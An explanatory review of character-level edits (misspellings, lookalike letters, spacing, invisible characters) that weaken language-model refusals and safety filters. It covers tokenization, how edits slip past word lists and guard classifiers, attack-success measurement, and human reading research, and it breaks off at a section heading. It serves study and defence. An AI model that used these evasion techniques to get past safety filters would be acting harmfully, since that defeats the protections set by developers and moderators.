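# Character-level edits that weaken AI refusals while the text stays readable: families, causes and countermeasures

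## What character-level edits are and what refusal training does

A character-level edit changes the letters, spaces, casing, punctuation or invisible characters of a text but keeps the words and their order. "How do I bkae braed?" contains two such edits. Adding a space inside "bread" or replacing a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one of the same shape would also count. Most people can easily read text with such edits, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often process it correctly too. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses a request in ordinary spelling sometimes answers it when a few characters are changed.

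Two conditions distinguish these edits from other ways around a model's safeguards. First, the altered text must stay human-readable, meaning that a person can recover the same request from it without tools or a key. Second, the model must respond less safely to the altered text than to the clean text. If it would have answered the clean request anyway, the edit had no effect, even if the answer is harmful.

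*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies of prompt security, puts character alteration in the same class as ciphers, encodings, translation and the rewriting of requests as code. That suits a catalogue of attacks, since all of these disguise a request without changing its aim. Defenders have reason to separate them, because someone checking a log of conversations can easily read a misspelt request but not one in a cipher or in Base64, which encodes text as a run of letters, digits and a few symbols. Translation differs from character-level edits because it replaces the words themselves, and role-play differs because it changes the story around the request and leaves every character alone. ASCII art, which draws large letters out of rows of symbols, is harder to classify because a person can read it, but it replaces the characters of the word with a picture.

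Edits vary in how readable they leave the text. Readers may not notice a lookalike letter at all, while a long word with all its inner letters scrambled can be unreadable even to a patient reader. Because readability is half of the definition, researchers should test whether people can still read the edited text rather than assume it.

### From characters to tokens

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the international standard, assigns a number to each character. The Latin "a" is 97 and the Cyrillic "а" is 1072, though most fonts draw them alike. Characters that look the same but have different codes are called homoglyphs. Unicode also includes invisible characters, such as the zero-width space. Two strings can therefore look identical on screen but be different to any program that compares them.

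Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer usually cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*). Each token has an integer ID, which the model uses to look up a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the token. The model computes with these vectors and receives no other information about the letters.

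Most tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text, and merges that pair into a new symbol. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Common words end up as one token, while rarer words stay in pieces. The vocabulary depends on the text used to build it, so a tokenizer built on web text full of the typo "teh" is more likely to have a token for it than one built on edited prose.

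The way a tokenizer splits a word can look arbitrary. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, splits "penguin" into p + enguin, although its vocabulary also allows peng + uin (Geh, Shao and Van Den Broeck, *Adversarial Tokenization*, 2025). The word's seven letters have six gaps, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to cut it, but only those whose pieces are all in the vocabulary count. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) formalizes the relation between strings and tokens. If τ turns a string x into tokens and κ turns tokens back into a string, then κ(τ(x)) = x always holds, but many other token sequences also decode to x.

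Geh and colleagues found that models still understand text cut in unusual ways, but that these cuts can weaken refusals. Re-cutting is not a character-level edit, because the text on the screen is still "penguin". A person typing into a chat window also can't control the cut. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) makes the same distinction, using typos as a comparison class because they change the visible text as well as its segmentation.

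An edit changes the string, and the cut then follows from the new string. Misspell the word as "pengiun" and the piece "enguin" no longer occurs in it, so the tokenizer has to use other pieces. A Cyrillic "е" has the same effect with no visible misspelling. Altıntaş and colleagues recorded what several real tokenizers do with an archaic spelling of "capital" and with a one-letter error in the Turkish word "saatteki" ("in the hour"):

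| Text | Tokenizer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| capitall | most of the 14 in the study | capit + all |
| capitall | XGLM | capital + l |
| saatteki (correct) | Llama 3.2 | sa + atte + ki |
| saatdeki (misspelt) | Llama 3.2 | sa + at + deki |
| saatteki (correct) | Gemma 2 | sa + atte + ki |
| saatdeki (misspelt) | Gemma 2 | saat + de + ki |

When "capital" is misspelt as "capitall", most of the tokenizers no longer produce the token for "capital" and instead produce one for the unrelated word "all". This splitting of a familiar word into more or different tokens is called fragmentation. It does not always make tokenization worse, since Gemma 2's tokenizer divides the misspelt Turkish word into its proper root and endings but fails to do so when the word is spelt correctly.

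Correctly spelt words can be fragmented too. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "Ostriches", which is split into O + str + ich + es, and reports that models generally do better on text in which no word is split. Fragmentation may not be the only way a changed letter affects a model. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six of their fourteen models got it wrong, although both words are whole tokens.

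### Pre-training and refusal training

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text and picks up language, facts and skills, including some its developer doesn't want it to pass on. Developers can filter the worst material out of the data beforehand, but most of the work on behaviour comes after pre-training, through what *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls post-training techniques. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards it for the kinds of answers that people rated highly. In some variants, another AI supplies the ratings, or the model learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers.

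Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a mechanism by which the model identifies a request as harmful and then refuses to carry it out. Both steps have to work, and a model may understand a misspelt request well enough to answer it but still fail to identify it as harmful. Learning to refuse requests with normal spelling does not guarantee that the model will refuse the same requests with altered spelling.

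According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), models without refusal training generally give harmful answers more often than their trained counterparts. The gap shrinks considerably when the researchers force both to begin their answers with the words of a refusal, which suggests that much of the training's effect is on the first few words. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) also found signs that trained models can still give harmful answers. Llama 2, a 2023 model, had refused all 50 harmful requests in their main test. When they drew 100 answers to each request in its original wording, a judge model classified at least one answer as harmful for half the requests.

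Models also differ widely in how often they answer undisguised harmful requests. Hong and colleagues tested eleven models on 100 such requests, half of them chosen because models tend to answer them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to none, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to 1%, and Ministral-8B, a small open model, to 55%. A model like Ministral-8B therefore has far fewer refusals for an edit to weaken.

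### The layers of a deployed system

Public chatbots usually combine a model with other safeguards. In a common arrangement, an input filter checks the request, the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The filters may be lists of forbidden words or guard classifiers, which are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. Mazeika and colleagues call these filters system-level defences, as opposed to model-level defences such as refusal training. In 2024, they described filtering as the most widely used defence in production.

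An edit can directly affect both the input filter and the model. A word list that contains "bread" does not match "braed". A guard classifier based on a language model also has a tokenizer, so altered spelling changes its input just as it changes the main model's. To produce a harmful answer, an edit has to get past the filter and avoid a refusal, while still leaving the model able to work out what the user wants.

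The output filter is less exposed to these edits because it checks the answer, which the model normally writes in ordinary spelling whatever the request looked like. An edit can still affect the filter indirectly, for instance if the model copies the odd spelling into its reply. Mazeika and colleagues also cite a warning that a model that has already failed to refuse could help a user get past the filter by encoding its output, and they recommend combining filters with defences inside the model.

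These layers affect how widely a test result applies. A researcher who runs an open model on a laboratory computer measures refusal training alone, while one who tests a commercial product measures the whole chain, usually without knowing which part stopped the request or let it through.

### How tests score success

A typical test needs a set of harmful requests, a way of altering them, a model and a judge. HarmBench, the benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues built, has served as the source of requests for many later studies. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text alone, which its makers chose so that most reasonable people would not want a public model to exhibit them. The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which the judge finds that the model gave harmful content:

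ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here x₁ to x_N are the test prompts for a behaviour y, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to xᵢ, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise.

The result depends heavily on c. The simplest judge looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without them as a success. HarmBench uses a trained classifier to check whether the model exhibited the behaviour or clearly tried to, so faulty computer code still counts if it attempts what was requested. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) is stricter and scores how useful the answer is, because a model can avoid refusing without providing anything of value.

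The rate of non-refusals can be far higher than the rate of harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data and measured a 96.0% success rate when they checked for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% when a judge applied the StrongREJECT criteria. Of the 50 selected answers they reviewed from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. Translation is not a character-level edit, but the same problem arises with misspelt text, because a reply that only corrects the spelling counts as a non-refusal even though it gives no harmful help.

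Better judges also disagree. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on the same 1,040 answers from two older open models and got attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator's labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The judges agreed unanimously on 928 answers and split on the other 112. Those 112 included 39 of the 48 answers that the annotator had marked as successes, so each of those 39 was missed by at least one judge.

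Judge error can also create apparent differences where none exist. If a model's true success rate is α, and a judge catches a fraction TPR of real successes and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of failures, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. One system scores 60% on average and the other 46%, because the judge makes different mistakes on their answers. They expect the same problem when comparing attack methods, since strange-looking prompts may draw confused answers that a judge mistakes for harmful ones.

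The number of tries matters as much. If a single try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance becomes 98% over 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues resampled Llama 2's answers to unaltered requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers highly variable, and counted a success for 83% of the requests. A test that gives an edited request many tries therefore has to give the unaltered request the same number.

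Clean requests are the baseline because the safety condition compares a model's behavior on clean and altered text. A high score on altered text means little if the requests were never harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a question about tips for using dating apps. A low score is also ambiguous, because a weak model can look safe just by failing to understand the requests. Ministral-8B's score fell from 55% on clean requests to an average of 25% under sixteen kinds of disguise, most of which changed the text more than a one-letter edit would. Hong and colleagues traced part of that drop to requests the model could no longer understand.

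### Who alters text

Peng and colleagues write that people try to get past safeguards to expose flaws, to test a model's limits, or to profit or do harm. Any of them can make character-level edits with little skill, since many of these edits need only a keyboard.

Far more people produce the same patterns by accident. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) treats typos as a natural result of slips and haste. Altıntaş and colleagues add other causes, such as typing Turkish on an English keyboard, text-recognition errors in scanned documents, and invisible characters picked up when copying between programs. In Farsi, some of those invisible characters are part of correct spelling and control how letters join. Japanese input software can turn Latin letters into full-width ones, which have different Unicode codes. *Evaluating the Robustness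 of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) found that this conversion barely affected the accuracy of the eleven models it covered. A filter that treated every unusual character as a sign of attack would block many of these users, even though the models could have answered their requests well.

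## The families of edits and what each one changes

Intention is a poor basis for sorting edits, because a program receives the same text, such as "braed", whether the writer slipped, was joking or wanted to get past a filter. Researchers have tried several other bases. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, survey the field and find no agreed definition of a misspelling. They describe one scheme with three categories and another with fourteen. Some schemes separate errors that real writers made from errors that a program generated, although a person could have made most of the generated ones too. Sociolinguists prefer the term "spelling variation", because writers often depart from the standard on purpose, for instance to represent a dialect or avoid censorship.

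Sorting edits by what they alter is more useful for safety work, because that determines what a filter or tokenizer receives and which repairs could work. An edit can reorder a word's letters, introduce a wrong letter, replace a letter with a lookalike, respell the word by sound, change its spacing, casing or punctuation, or add invisible characters. People often combine several of these.

The English examples below all start from "The bakery sells fresh bread every morning." How an edit changes the tokens depends on the tokenizer, but a common word like "bread" usually has its own token, and most edits stop the tokenizer from using it.

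### Letter order

Swapping inner letters gives "The bakrey sells fersh braed evrey mroning." Each word keeps its length and its first and last letters, and most readers can read the sentence with little trouble. This ability is popularly called typoglycemia and is best known from an internet meme, written in scrambled words, that credits the discovery to Cambridge University and says that only the first and last letters have to stay in place. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, quote the meme but point out that there seems to be no evidence for the claim about first and last letters.

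In Unicode, "bread" is 98, 114, 101, 97, 100 and "braed" is 98, 114, 97, 101, 100. Only the order of the numbers differs, so a program that ignored order would treat the two words as identical. Belinkov and Bisk built a translation model that ignored letter order by representing each word as the average of its letters' vectors. Scrambling had no effect on it, but such a model also represents "bread" and "beard" identically.

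Tokenization depends on the order of letters. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "apepl", a scrambled "apple", which a tokenizer may split into ap + e + pl. A five-letter word that fits in one token has five characters per token, while the same letters split into three tokens average about 1.7. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a filter that checks for this drop in the average.

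To catch every swapped word, a word list would have to include all the scrambles of each entry, which would make it very long and block innocent words such as "beard". Swaps also weaken the model's own refusal, since a model that interprets a misspelt word correctly may still not refuse.

### Letters changed by mistake

Ordinary typing errors can drop a letter, double one or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard, as in "The bakry sells fresh breead every mornimg." All three errors are visible, though a fast reader may miss them. Unicode assigns each character a number, so "bakry" has one number fewer than "bakery", "breead" has an extra 101 (e), and "mornimg" has 109 (m) where "morning" has 110 (n).

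Spell-checkers often measure such errors by Levenshtein distance. Moe and Roald (2026), in *Stringalign*, define it as

L = N_I + N_D + N_R

where the three terms count the insertions, deletions and replacements in the shortest way of turning one string into another. "Breead" is at distance 1 from "bread". "Braed" is at distance 2, because the measure has no operation for a swap and counts two replacements. A filter that accepted anything within distance 1 of "bread" would catch "breead" but would also match "broad", and at distance 2 it would match "cream" as well.

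Misspellings caused particular trouble for older classifiers, which used a fixed dictionary of whole words. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) explains that such a dictionary holds far fewer words than there are possible strings. There are 26⁵, or almost 12 million, five-letter strings alone. The classifier gave every word outside its dictionary the same "unknown" vector, so it could not distinguish a misspelt insult from any other unknown word.

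BPE tokenizers avoid this problem by splitting unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, but the pieces may have little to do with the word, as when "capitall" became capit + all. An extra letter can also merge with its neighbours, as often happened when Zhuo and colleagues inserted a capital A throughout a text. The model had more trouble with that text than when they forced every character into a separate token.

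People misspell words on purpose as well as by accident. Sperduti and Moreo mention writers who stretch "wow" over a dozen letters for emphasis. Accidental errors are not uniformly random. Belinkov and Bisk used a collection of corrections from French Wikipedia. Max and Wisniewski, who compiled it, had found mainly wrong accents, confused homophones and wrong verb endings. Essays by learners of Czech had capitalization errors and confused pairs of consonants such as z and s. A test that only replaces letters at random therefore leaves out many of the errors and deliberate misspellings that people type.

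### Letters replaced by lookalikes

Some substitutions replace a letter with a character that looks similar. Using digits gives "The bakery sells fr3sh br3ad every m0rning," and using accented letters gives "The bakery sells frésh bréad every mórning." A homoglyph gives "The bаkery sells fresh bread every morning," where the second letter of "bakery" is Cyrillic. Readers see the digits and accents at once, but in most fonts they can't distinguish the Cyrillic letter from a Latin "a".

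*Broken-Token* lists leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, together with Base64 and the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. Leetspeak counts as a character-level edit as long as people can read it by sight. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of spellings people have used online, gives "dem0cr@ts" and "democrāts" as examples of edits made by earlier attack programs. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) includes "w!k!p3d!4", which is harder to read for anyone who doesn't know the convention.

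These edits change character codes in different ways. Writing "bread" as "br3ad" replaces code 101 with 51, and swapping a Latin "a" for the Cyrillic "а" also changes the code. An accented "é" can be encoded as the single character 233 or as a plain "e" followed by the combining accent 769, and the two look the same.

Unicode defines four standard forms of normalisation, which mainly deal with duplicate encodings. As Moe and Roald explain, all four give the two encodings of an accented letter a single representation, and the two "compatibility" forms also turn decorative letters, such as a Gothic "𝔗", into plain ones. None of them converts a Cyrillic "а" to a Latin "a", since these are separate letters that look alike. The Unicode Consortium publishes separate lists of such lookalikes. Normalisation does not remove accents either, since doing so would make French words such as "péché" (sin)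 and "pêche" (peach) identical.

If one letter in "bakery" is Cyrillic, a tokenizer cannot use its ordinary token for the word and has to build it from other pieces, at least one of which contains the Cyrillic letter. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) made this change to one letter of "paypal". Google Translate had correctly returned "PayPal" in Russian for the original, but it returned the Russian word for "papa" for the altered version.

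Lookalike characters interfere most directly with keyword matching, because matching compares character codes, and a lookalike has a different code from the letter it resembles. A moderator who searches a log for "bakery" will not find a copy of the word that contains a lookalike, even when it is visible on the screen. Classifiers and refusal-trained models have a related problem, because they learned mostly from text in which English words contain only Latin letters.

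Other scripts offer more ways to change a character's shape. Many Chinese characters consist of parts that are also characters. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese text with altered characters, gives the example of splitting 加 ("add") into 力口, the characters for "strength" and "mouth". "Please add sugar", 请加糖, then becomes 请力口糖. A writer can also use the similar Japanese letters カロ. To a Chinese reader both versions look like a slightly wide 加, but the character code 21152 has been replaced by 21147 and 21475 in the first version and by 12459 and 12525 in the second. Unicode normalisation has no rule for rejoining the parts.

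Some scripts also have more than one official encoding or written form. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), a study of Tibetan, notes that Chinese national standards contain two sets of codes for Tibetan characters, and that Chinese has both simplified and traditional characters. Someone can therefore write the same word in two correct ways, and a filter built for one may miss the other.

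### Respelling by sound

"The baykery sellz phresh bred evry morning" looks odd but is easy to understand when read aloud. All its characters are ordinary Latin letters, so only their sequence is unusual. "Bred" is a correct English word, so a tokenizer may represent it with a normal token for the wrong word, as happened when "week" became "weak" in the earlier example.

People often respell words this way. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected over 600,000 altered spellings from 18 million sentences that people had written online. One example is "republikan", which they argue most readers will take to mean "republican" because the two sound alike and the sentence supports that reading. They also checked how natural earlier machine-made edits were, and found that only 7% of the altered offensive words TextBugger could generate appeared in 34 million news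 comments. The check covered only offensive words, but it suggests that tests with generated typos may reveal little about how people disguise words in practice.

Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames, can match such spellings. It keeps the first letter of a word, drops the vowels and a few weak consonants, and replaces the remaining consonants with digits, using the same digit for similar sounds. "Bread" and "bred" both become B630, but so do "bird" and "board". Because Soundex always keeps the first letter, it fails to match "phresh" (P620) with "fresh" (F620). Le and colleagues extended it to recognize lookalike symbols and to keep more of a word's opening letters.

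Many Chinese characters have the same or similar pronunciations. A familiar joke on the Chinese internet replaces 喜欢 (xǐhuan, "like") with 稀饭 (xīfàn, "rice porridge"), which turns 我喜欢面包 ("I like bread") into 我稀饭面包 ("I porridge bread"). Each character is common and correctly written, but the combination is strange. Wang and colleagues cite several datasets of toxic posts disguised with homophones, including one drawn from posts where people had made the substitutions spontaneously.

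Phonetic spellings are difficult for spell-checkers, which Le and colleagues say usually rely on a fixed list of common errors and a limit on edit distance. "Phresh" is two edits from "fresh", the same distance as "braed" from "bread". A classifier has to match the unfamiliar spelling to a word in its vocabulary, and the model has to make the same connection to refuse. A word list can include known variants, but people keep inventing new ones.

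### Spacing, casing and punctuation

"The b a k e r y sells fresh br.ead every MoRNinG" keeps every letter of the original sentence in order. Each added space inserts character code 32, and the full stop inserts 46. Changing case replaces a letter's code, so "m" (109) becomes "M" (77). Readers notice these edits but rarely have to guess the words.

Most tokenizers use spaces to decide where words begin. A spaced-out "b a k e r y" usually becomes at least one token per letter. A few spaces can instead split a word into other real words, as when "together" becomes "to get her", three very common tokens unrelated to the original meaning. Li and colleagues avoided putting spaces into longer words for this reason.

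Changing the case of letters has no effect on a system that first converts all text to lower case. Le and colleagues compared classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that developers often adapted for classification. The version of BERT they used ignores case, so it treated "democrats" and "democRATs" as the same word, while RoBERTa treated them as different words. Current chat models generally preserve case, since it carries information in names, abbreviations and computer code. Le and colleagues also found that people use capitals to highlight a second word inside the first, and hyphens to break a word up, as in "de-pres-sion".

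*Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) cites studies suggesting that mixed case and jumbled inner letters do not affect people, but adds that psychologists disagree about when such changes become perceptible. The paper raises this because a model's changed answer only counts as a failure if people would have given the same answer to both versions of the text.

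Spacing and punctuation edits make keyword matching harder because they move or hide word boundaries. Removing all spaces and full stops would restore a split word such as "bread", but it would also join separate words, and letters from neighbouring words could then spell a listed keyword. The edits also break the word into fragments for both a classifier and the main model.

### Invisible characters

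Inserting an invisible character into a sentence leaves it looking the same. If "The bakery sells fresh bread every morning" has a zero-width space between the "br" and the "ead" of "bread", the word has six characters instead of five, and a search for "bread" does not find it. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* points out that the zero-width non-joiner, one of the invisible characters needed for Persian spelling, has no use in most other languages.

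Boucher and colleagues define an imperceptible change as one that either leaves the displayed text exactly as it was or is too subtle for an average reader to notice in common fonts. They distinguish four kinds. Homoglyphs are one, and the other three use characters that readers do not see:

- Invisible characters take up no space on the screen, though an unusual font may draw them.
- Direction controls, which exist so that Arabic or Hebrew can appear in the same line as English, make the screen show characters in a different order from the one in which the computer stores them.
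- Deletion controls, such as the backspace character, remove the preceding character from the display but leave it in the stored text.

The effect of a direction control is easiest to see with numbers. Boucher and colleagues prepared a sentence that appeared on screen as "Send money to account 1234" but had the digits stored in reverse. A program translated it into French with the account number 4321, because it correctly read the digits in their stored order. Deletion controls are less practical, because text copied from a screen usually doesn't include the deleted characters.

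Invisible characters inside a word force the tokenizer to split it. In the models that Boucher and colleagues studied, each such character became the "unknown" vector and could split the surrounding word into several shorter ones. Current tokenizers can usually represent invisible characters by their bytes instead of treating them as unknown, but they still split the word. Zhuo and colleagues show that "the" becomes three separate letters, each followed by an extra token.

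Zero-width characters cause problems for every automatic part of a safety system, because the word list, the guard classifier and the main model all receive a different string from the one on the screen. A human moderator is unlikely to notice them, since the text looks normal. Unicode normalisation leaves them in place. A separate step can delete them, but it has to make exceptions for languages that need them.

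### Earlier attacks on filters and translation systems

Altered spelling was a security problem long before chatbots. The earliest case Boucher and colleagues found is from July 2000, when scammers registered a copy of PayPal's web address with a capital "I" in place of the final "l". Language-processing researchers paid less attention to altered spelling. According to Sperduti and Moreo, most text on the web before about 2010 was fairly well edited, and work on misspellings mostly aimed to correct them.

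*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, February 2017) tested a new toxicity filter from Google and its sister company Jigsaw. Swapping two letters in "stupid" lowered the filter's toxicity score for "It's stupid and wrong" from 89% to 17%. Putting a full stop inside the same word lowered another sentence's score from 86% to 2%. The study covered only nine sentences with edits chosen by hand, and the filter was somewhat robust to random misspellings, so the results showed that the weakness existed but not how common it was. Hosseini and colleagues suggested checking the spelling before scoring a comment, but warned that this could cause more false alarms.

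Later the same year, Belinkov and Bisk showed that harmless errors had a similar effect on machine translation. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. A system that scored 42.5 on clean French text scored 10.5 when most words had two letters swapped, and 17.4 when the errors came from real writers. Google's spell-checker raised Google Translate's score on misspelt German from 18.6 to 25.0. On Czech it lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2, probably because Czech words have so many endings that the checker often chose the wrong one.

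*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on artificial typos recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the translation quality lost to real errors, with almost no loss on clean text. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a separate word-recognition model in front of a BERT classifier that judged whether reviews were positive. One well-chosen character change had reduced the classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the extra model brought it back to 75%.

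In the same year, Eger and colleagues wrote a program that replaced letters with similar-looking ones rather than adding typos. The systems they tested lost up to 82% of their performance, while six people who tried to restore the sentences recovered at least 93% of the characters in every condition. Accents are among the easiest of these changes to undo. When Le and colleagues later ran the program against a RoBERTa toxicity classifier, it succeeded every time, but only 9% of the time once they had stripped the accents. Stripping accents does not correct misspellings that have none, such as "republikan".

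*Fall of Giants* (2021) describes phishing emails from late 2018 that hid zero-width characters in malicious links to get past Microsoft's filters, and says it was the first study of how these characters affect machine-learning services. Two months after that paper, Boucher and colleagues extended the idea to four kinds of imperceptible change. All eight language systems they tested were vulnerable, including translation and toxicity systems and commercial products from Google, Microsoft and IBM. In one example, a toxicity rating fell from 96.8% to 8.2% with no visible change to the text.

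Character-level edits also affect systems other than language models. In *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), Boucher used hidden characters to manipulate search engine results, and direction controls to write code that looked different to a human reviewer from what the computer would run. After 99 days of private warnings, the makers of dozens of programming tools issued patches.

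Most of these older systems failed because they could no longer read the text. A toxicity filter that did not recognize "stuipd" had no evidence of an insult. A chatbot can often work out what a misspelt request means, so its failure to refuse needs another explanation. The earlier studies still matter for guard classifiers, which must label text correctly and may be much smaller than the model they protect.

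### Borderline cases

Some edits make text unreadable to people when taken too far. In one test, Zhuo and colleagues shuffle all the letters within words, so that a maths problem begins "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi" (a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber). They rate its readability as low, against medium for typos and high for invisible characters. A person might solve short words like anagrams, but few would manage a whole paragraph. If a model answers such text, it has decoded something that a human moderator could not easily check, so heavy scrambling is more like a cipher than a typo. Reversed text is similar, but a patient reader can undo it with a simple rule.

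Splitting Chinese characters into too many parts also makes them hard to read. Wang and colleagues give the example of a phrase meaning "narrow-minded", split into so many small parts that readers struggle to identify it. They consider such forms poor tests of moderation and kept only those from which a person could recover the character. In a check of 572 of the forms they kept, two annotators identified the original character 99% of the time without a surrounding sentence.

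Lookalike edits can also produce the wrong letter. Eger and colleagues' program sometimes turned an "h" into a "b", which changes the word instead of disguising it. Altered numbers were especially hard to recover because the rest of the sentence doesn't show what the right digit was. Combining edits can also make a word hard to recognize. "World" remains clear with one letter missing or replaced, but most people would need a surrounding sentence to understand "w0adl", Zhuo and colleagues' example of several errors at once.

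In the table, "normalisation" means the four standard Unicode forms alone, without extra steps such as lowercasing, removing accents or correcting spelling.

| Family | What changes | What it exploits | How visible | Undone by standard normalisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter order | Positions of inner letters | Exact matching; dependence of tokens on letter order | Visible, easy to overlook | No |
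| Letter errors | Letters missing, added or wrong | Fixed vocabularies; limits of spell-checking | Visible, easy to overlook | No |
| Digits and symbols for letters | Letter replaced by a similar shape | Comparison by code instead of shape | Obvious | No |
| Accents | Mark added to a letter | Comparison by code; rare tokens | Visible | No; it only makes the encoding consistent |
| Homoglyphs | Letter from another alphabet | Comparison by code; rare tokens | Usually invisible | No for other alphabets; compatibility forms restore decorative and full-width letters |
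| Split Chinese characters | One character becomes two or more | Tokens and word lists based on whole characters | Visible, often easy to read | No |
| Respelling by sound | Letters or characters with a similar pronunciation | Spell-checkers' distance limits; unfamiliar or misleading tokens | Obvious | No |
| Spacing and punctuation | Word boundaries | Matching of whole words; splitting into single letters | Obvious | No; compatibility forms only turn some special spaces into ordinary ones |
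| Casing | Capital and small letters | Case-sensitive matching and tokens | Obvious | No |
| Invisible characters | Hidden characters in the stored text | Difference between stored and displayed text | Invisible in common fonts | Generally no |
| Heavy scrambling (borderline) | Positions of all letters | Models' ability to read what people can't | Obvious, often unreadable | No |

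## Reading tests: what people and models still understand

Psychologists began measuring how well people read jumbled words decades before such text was used with chatbots. Their experiments show roughly which edits leave text readable to people. More recent tests with similar text show that language models handle some edits far better than people do and others far worse.

### How people read jumbled words

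The meme about first and last letters began to circulate in September 2003. A language researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge looked for the study it describes and found no one there working on the topic. The closest match was Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at Nottingham University. Rawlinson later wrote that randomizing the middle letters had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding.

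Many sentences that follow the meme's rule are still hard to read. The Unit's page gives the example "Big ccunoil tax ineesacrs tihs yaer hvae seezueqd the inmcoes of mnay pneosenirs", a jumbled news report about council tax increases that had squeezed pensioners' incomes. The meme is easier because many of its words are too short to change much and none of its jumbled words spells another word. Words are also easier to read when neighbouring letters are swapped ("porbelm") than when letters move further ("pborlem").

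Rayner, White and colleagues (*Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, 2006) measured how much jumbled letters hinder reading by tracking the eye movements of thirty students as they read eighty sentences. They swapped letters in about 40% of the words, all content words with more than four letters.

| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | problem | 255 | – |
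| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| End | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, but half of them said they had not understood a few of the words. Rayner and colleagues expected a greater slowdown if every word had contained a swap.

Replacing letters slows readers more than rearranging them. In a 1975 experiment that Rayner and colleagues cite, reading time doubled when letters inside a word were replaced with similar-looking ones ("pncblem") and tripled when the replacements looked different ("prkylem"). It quadrupled when the dissimilar letters were at the beginning of a word.

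*Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* (Warrington, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) found the same order of difficulty in 20 young adults and 20 adults aged 65 or over. Both groups understood the sentences well, answering 94% of questions correctly on average. Afterwards, the readers circled any words they could not understand. Thirty-one of the 40 circled no jumbled words and nobody circled more than two, but they circled nine out of ten random strings such as "eoynam". All the swaps involved two neighbouring letters, so the result does not extend to words scrambled throughout.

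Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020) offer one explanation for this tolerance in *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex*. In their model, the brain adds up its responses to each letter and compares the result with known words. A jumbled word has the right letters, so it still resembles the original.

Tolerance may also depend on the writing system. In many languages, people identify a word more easily after briefly seeing it with two letters swapped than after seeing it with wrong letters. Earlier studies did not find this advantage in Korean. Lee, Lally and Rastle (2021), in *Masked transposition priming effects are observed in Korean in the same–different task*, did find it when readers only had to judge whether two strings matched, which suggests that the difference between Korean and other languages arises when people identify words. Researchers therefore can't use English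 experiments to judge how readable edited Korean text is.

### GPT-4 and scrambled text

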